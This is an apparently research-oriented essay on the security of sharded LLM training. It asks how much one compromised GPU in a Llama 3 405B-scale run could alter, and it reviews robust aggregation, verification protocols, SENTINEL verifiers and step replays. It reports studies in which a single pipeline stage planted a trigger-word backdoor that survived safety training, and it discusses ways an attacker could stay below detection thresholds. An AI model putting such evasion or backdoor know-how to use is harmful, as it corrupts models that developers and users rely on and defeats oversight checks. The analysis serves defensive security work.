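*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the configurations Meta used for Llama 3 405B. With 16,384 GPUs, tensor and pipeline parallelism divided the model into 8 × 16 = 128 slices of about 3.2 billion weights. A group of 128 data-parallel GPUs shared each slice, and each GPU owned about 25 million of its weights. These figures are averages, because Meta gave the first and last pipeline stages one layer fewer to make room for the embedding and the output calculation. In another phase with 8,192 GPUs, only 64 GPUs shared each slice, so each owned about 49 million weights.

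| Layout | What the GPU can write directly | What it influences only through averaging | What it can observe | Who holds another copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated data parallelism | Its own copy of a slice (3.2 billion weights) | The other 127 copies of the slice | The whole slice and its optimizer state | 127 GPUs |
| Sharded data parallelism | 25 million master weights, which 128 GPUs use | The rest of the slice | Working copy of the slice, optimizer state for its own 25 million weights | Nobody, except in checkpoints |
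| Hybrid sharding, 16 groups of 8 | 395 million master weights, which 8 GPUs use | The rest of the slice and the other groups' copies | Working copy of the slice, optimizer state for its own 395 million weights | 15 GPUs, unless the groups divide the master copies |
| Tensor parallelism | Only weights in its eighth of each matrix | The other seven eighths | Full activations in its stage | Nobody in its group, except for small undivided weights |
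| Pipeline parallelism | Only weights in its own stage | The other 15 stages | Activations and gradients from neighbouring stages | Nobody in its pipeline |

The sharded row describes Meta's run. The replicated and hybrid rows show the same 128 GPUs arranged differently, and the limits in the tensor and pipeline rows apply to all three.

A compromised GPU has much more power over a weight it can write directly than over one it can only influence through averaged gradients. The peak learning rate for Llama 3 405B was 0.00008, and Adam moves a weight by about that much per step if its gradients keep the same sign. Moving a weight by 0.08 with false gradients would take about 1,000 steps, while the GPU that owns the weight could do it in one.

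However, a GPU already has some of this power under replication. When 128 GPUs run a ring all-reduce, each one finishes the sum for one piece of the gradient and passes it on. That piece covers about 25 million weights, as many as the GPU would own under sharding. A compromised GPU could therefore set the gradients for those weights on all 128 replicas. The replicas would still apply those gradients with their own optimizers, so Adam would limit the size of each step, a limit that sharding removes.

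An intruder may control more than one GPU. Meta's servers have eight GPUs each, and a tensor-parallel group of eight normally sits in one server. An intruder who controlled the whole server could write to 0.05% of the weights, or about 200 million, compared with 0.006% from one GPU.

A single GPU can read only 0.8% of the weights, however the 128 GPUs are arranged. An attacker who controls it may learn more about the training data. A GPU in a middle pipeline stage receives activations instead of text, but *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) shows that a compromised stage can recover private training text from them.

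### Why one dishonest member can dictate an average

Suppose four honest GPUs report gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same weight, and a fifth reports 100. The average is about 20.9, compared with about 1.1 for the honest GPUs alone. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single dishonest participant can make the average equal any value if it knows the other contributions. The same is true of sums and weighted averages, because the dishonest participant can always choose a contribution that produces the total it wants.

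Their alternative, Krum, selects one contribution instead of averaging them all. It scores each contribution by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. With five members, of whom one may be dishonest, Krum counts two neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while 100 scores about 19,500, so Krum picks 1.0. The proof requires more than 2f + 2 members if f of them are dishonest.

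In its basic form, Krum keeps one GPU's gradient and discards the rest. It also needs each GPU's gradient separately, whereas a ring all-reduce passes on only partial sums.

Krum and similar methods need comparable contributions, such as data-parallel gradients, which all estimate the gradient of the same weights. The partial outputs in a tensor-parallel group aren't comparable, because each comes from a different slice of a matrix. An unusual partial output is therefore no sign that a GPU is compromised, and one GPU in the group can control the sum.

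The honest contributions must also be similar to one another. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, define a robust average as one whose expected distance from the honest average is at most

c δ r

Here r is the average distance between two honest contributions, δ is an upper limit on the share of dishonest members, and c depends on the method. If all honest contributions were identical, r would be zero and the robust average would be exact. When participants train on different kinds of data, r stays large and some error remains however long they train. A company's cluster has an advantage because all its replicas can draw examples from the same shuffled dataset.

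Even then, honest gradients vary by chance, and an attacker can hide within that variation. Malinovsky and colleagues note that many robust averages have failed to filter out small errors that persist over time. Their method therefore averages each worker's momentum, which includes its past gradients, so that random noise partly cancels and a persistent bias stands out more.

Averaging can also spread a hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how honest participants can acquire one without training on the attacker's data. The behaviour is hard to detect because existing methods for screening updates were designed for classifiers. For instance, a language model that refuses requests at the attacker's signal can seem merely cautious.

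Robust averaging also requires that the machine calculating the average be reliable. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable central server. Under full sharding, the GPU that holds each weight collects that weight's gradients, so a compromised GPU can calculate the robust average correctly and then apply a different update.

### Checking GPUs that each sum one piece

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that needs no trusted server. It is meant for volunteers who train a model together over the internet. As in a reduce-scatter, each participant, or peer, combines one piece of the gradient for the whole group:

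1. Every peer publishes hashes of its own gradient, so it can't change the gradient afterwards.
2. Each peer collects its piece from all the others and calculates a robust average, which limits the pull of contributions far from the centre. It publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
3. The peers jointly draw a random direction that none of them could have predicted.
4. Each peer calculates how far its own contribution lies from each average along that direction, and publishes the number. If an average is correct, the numbers for it add up to zero.
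5. Randomly chosen validators recalculate the gradients of other randomly chosen peers. The group bans any peer whose gradient was false, and any validator that makes a false accusation.

Suppose three peers contribute (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 0) for two weights. These are close enough that the robust average equals the ordinary one, (3, 2). If the random direction is (1, 2), the peers publish −2, 4 and −2, which add up to zero. If the peer responsible for this piece reports (4, 2) instead, the published numbers become −3, 3 and −3. These add up to −3, so the other peers know the average is wrong.

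An error of (2, −1) would pass the test with this direction, so the peer must commit to its result before the group draws the direction.

The test adds little traffic because each peer publishes single numbers instead of whole gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues used the protocol to train the language model ALBERT-large in a group where almost half the peers were dishonest.

The protocol requires an honest majority and training data that every peer can read. It also assumes that each peer applies the averaged gradient to its own full copy of the weights. Under full sharding, each shard is updated only by its owner, so the other peers would have to check that update as well. With Adam, the update depends on running averages that only the owner stores.

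### Dishonest stages in pipeline training

Within a single pipeline, each stage receives activations from only one other stage, so it has no other copy to average or compare them with. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several language models while a simulated attacker falsified the output of a middle stage in 30% or 70% of the training iterations.

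With false gradients in 70% of iterations, the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text rose from 30 to 2,128. With false gradients in 30%, it was 28, slightly better than without an attack. Results for other models and datasets were inconsistent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models without an attack were overfitting, which would make them a weak baseline. The attacker could also target a different stage in each iteration, which one compromised GPU can't do.

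One defence has each stage repeat the previous stage's calculation and compare the results. This kept perplexity low, but it duplicates most of the work. *Verde* (2025), which has several servers run the same training program and settles disagreements between them, also at least doubles the computation.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) avoid the duplication by placing trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and flags workers whose values are too far from that average. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, with eight workers per stage, two of them dishonest.

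| What dishonest workers falsified | Kinds of attack tested | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Kinds never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations | 12 | 3.89 to 11.76 | 3.81 to 3.84 | 0 |
| Gradients | 12 | 3.89 to 10.81 | 3.82 to 3.99 | 4 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, workers that stay below the detection threshold can shift the result by at most an amount proportional to the threshold. But the undetected attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17. In the single-GPU experiments with recurring hardware faults, an increase of about 0.1 was equivalent to losing a third of the training steps. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but an attacker could waste a lot of computing without being noticed.

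The method needs honest workers in the first and last stages, an honest majority in every stage, and no attack during the first 1,000 steps. It doesn't cover dishonesty in the all-reduce or attempts to plant a hidden behaviour.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who controls one pipeline stage could plant such a behaviour. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations about finance, using four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled only the second stage and wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever they contained a secret trigger word.

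After fine-tuning, the model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger word. A model fine-tuned without an attacker answered 20%. The validation loss was almost the same in both cases, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack. The researchers then gave the model additional safety training, and the trigger still worked for more than 60% of the requests. They leave defences to future work.

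### What carries over to one company's cluster

These studies of dishonest participants assume open training, in which strangers contribute computers over the internet. Errors spread the same way inside a company's cluster, since later stages use whatever activations they receive. The damage figures transfer less well, because a quarter of the workers in the SENTINEL experiment were dishonest, compared with one GPU in 16,384 here. If that GPU sends false activations, it spoils the gradients of one replica in 128.

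Some of the defences would be easier to use in a company's cluster, because the operator can start with machines it has checked, give every replica the same kind of data and make training deterministic. Only one of the 128 GPUs that share the affected slice would be compromised. SENTINEL's verifiers would need some adaptation, because in open training they can run on the computers that already relay data between stages, but Meta's stages send data to one another directly. The receiving GPU could do the checking instead, since it would normally be uncompromised.

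The assumption of an honest majority could also fail more suddenly in a company's cluster than among volunteers' computers, which belong to different people. Machines in a cluster usually run the same software, so an intruder who compromises that software could control many GPUs at once, including the ones meant to check each other.

### The argument that sharding makes one GPU more dangerous

The argument has four premises:

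1. Under full sharding, a GPU is the sole owner of its weights.
2. Nobody checks its updates.
3. The changes it makes last.
4. Control of a small part of the weights is enough to produce an effect that the attacker has chosen.

How well each layout resists a compromised GPU depends on the attacker's goal. Crashing a run or making the model worse is much easier than planting a specific hidden behaviour.

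### Sole ownership

An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to control the only copy of any weights. Under replication, a single NaN in one GPU's gradient spreads to every replica when the gradients are averaged. Controlling the only copy mainly makes recovery harder, because the operator needs a checkpoint from before the attack.

Ownership matters more for a hidden behaviour, because the behaviour has to end up in the finished model. Under replication, an altered copy is saved only if it belongs to the replica that writes the checkpoint. A randomly chosen GPU in Meta's configuration has a 1 in 128 chance of being in that replica, but if it is, it determines a whole slice of 3.2 billion weights. Under full sharding, every GPU's weights go into the checkpoint, but each GPU determines only 25 million. On average, a randomly chosen GPU determines 25 million saved weights under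 either layout.

An attacker who can choose the GPU could therefore alter far more of the finished model under replication than under full sharding. However, replication would also leave the operator with 127 correct copies that could expose the change, while full sharding would leave none.

Hybrid sharding restores some of those copies. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) describes an arrangement that keeps them on different machines. An intruder confined to one machine can't alter the copies on the others, so comparing the copies would expose the change.

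The number of weights one compromised GPU controls also depends on how the system assigns weights to owners. *MatrixFSDP* gives each owner complete matrices and is most useful in runs that span many machines. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 405B has 16,384 × 53,248 weights, which tensor parallelism splits into slices of 109 million. A GPU that owned one slice would control more than four times as many weights as the average GPU in Meta's run.

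### Unchecked updates

In ordinary FSDP, nobody checks an owner's update, and the detector that Lei and colleagues run at ByteDance doesn't yet cover it either.

But this is a software choice and can be changed. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records a fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before and after every step. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, so a change made between steps causes a mismatch. A change made during a step causes no mismatch and can only be found by replaying the step, so the system replays a random sample of steps.

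Tests of the system covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using both DDP and FSDP. For the largest model, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It is designed for a harder case than a single compromised GPU, in which the whole training team may be dishonest, but it relies on a protected program that the team can't alter.

Random replays work best against an attacker who has to act often. If the system replays 1% of steps, one false step has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The chance that 100 false steps all escape is 37%, and for 500 it is 0.7%. An attacker who sends false gradients may need hundreds of steps because Adam limits how much each one can change the weights. A shard's owner can make a large change in a single step, which random replays would probably miss.

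*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) moves the official weights and optimizer state from the GPU to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software can't alter. The GPU only calculates gradients, and the trusted hardware recalculates a random sample of them. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the trusted hardware would have to update hundreds of billions of weights at every step.

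Replays also differ in how closely the results must match. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training and allows small differences between gradients instead. An attacker could try to stay within that tolerance. ByteDance's experience suggests that exact replay is feasible in a cluster that one company controls.

In Meta's configuration, a second GPU could check every update with fairly little overhead. The master copies and optimizer state for 25 million weights take 12 bytes per weight, or about 0.3 GB of a GPU's 80 GB of memory. If two GPUs in different machines received the same gradients and performed the same update, any difference between their results would show that at least one was wrong. Each GPU would have to receive the gradients for a second shard, which would increase network traffic. This is a form of hybrid sharding in which the operator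 compares the copies.

### Lasting changes

Under full sharding, gradients pull an accidentally corrupted weight back towards a good value, but only if the GPU that owns the weight applies them. An attacker who controls that GPU can ignore the gradients and hold the weight at any value for as long as they keep control.

The attacker may lose control of the shard before the run ends. If a healthy GPU takes it over early enough, training can correct changes that raise the loss.

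A hidden behaviour is harder to train away. If the trigger never appears in the training data, the behaviour doesn't affect the loss, so no gradient acts against it directly. Training may still disturb it by changing the same weights for other reasons. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, additional safety training erased the behaviour when the attacker made the whole change at the start, but not when the attacker remained active during fine-tuning.

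Their fine-tuned model was also close to its final state. Early in pretraining, the weights still have much more changing to do, so a behaviour planted then would have to survive far more training.

### A small part of the weights

An attacker can crash a run by corrupting a single weight. If the GPU that owns the weight sets it to 10³⁸, the activations overflow and the loss becomes NaN. But the operator notices at once and loses only the work since the last clean checkpoint, and each further crash gives the operator another chance to find the compromised GPU. Making the model slightly worse over a long period would be harder to notice, but a GPU that owns 0.006% of the weights may not be able to do much harm this way while keeping the loss normal.

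In the published experiment on planting a hidden behaviour, the attacker controlled a quarter of the model's layers, about 4,000 times the share that one GPU owns in Meta's run. That quarter contained roughly 250 million weights, only about ten times the 25 million that one of Meta's GPUs owns.

The attacker also had a copy of the starting model and knew which layers the compromised stage held. Open fine-tuning projects usually start from a public model, so an attacker can easily get a copy. In a company's pretraining run, the weights exist only inside the cluster, and one GPU can read less than 1% of them. An attacker would need to steal a checkpoint or find a method that works without the rest of the model.

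There is some evidence that a hidden behaviour doesn't require many weights. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* studies participants who leave the original model unchanged and train only an adapter, a set of added weights that is usually a small fraction of the model's size. An adapter can still carry a hidden behaviour. However, adapters usually act on layers throughout the model, and the attacker can train all of the adapter's weights together. An owner in Meta's run has a fixed set of weights in one pipeline stage, and the honest GPUs keep changing everything around them. It seems no one has tested whether 25 million weights in that position would be enough.
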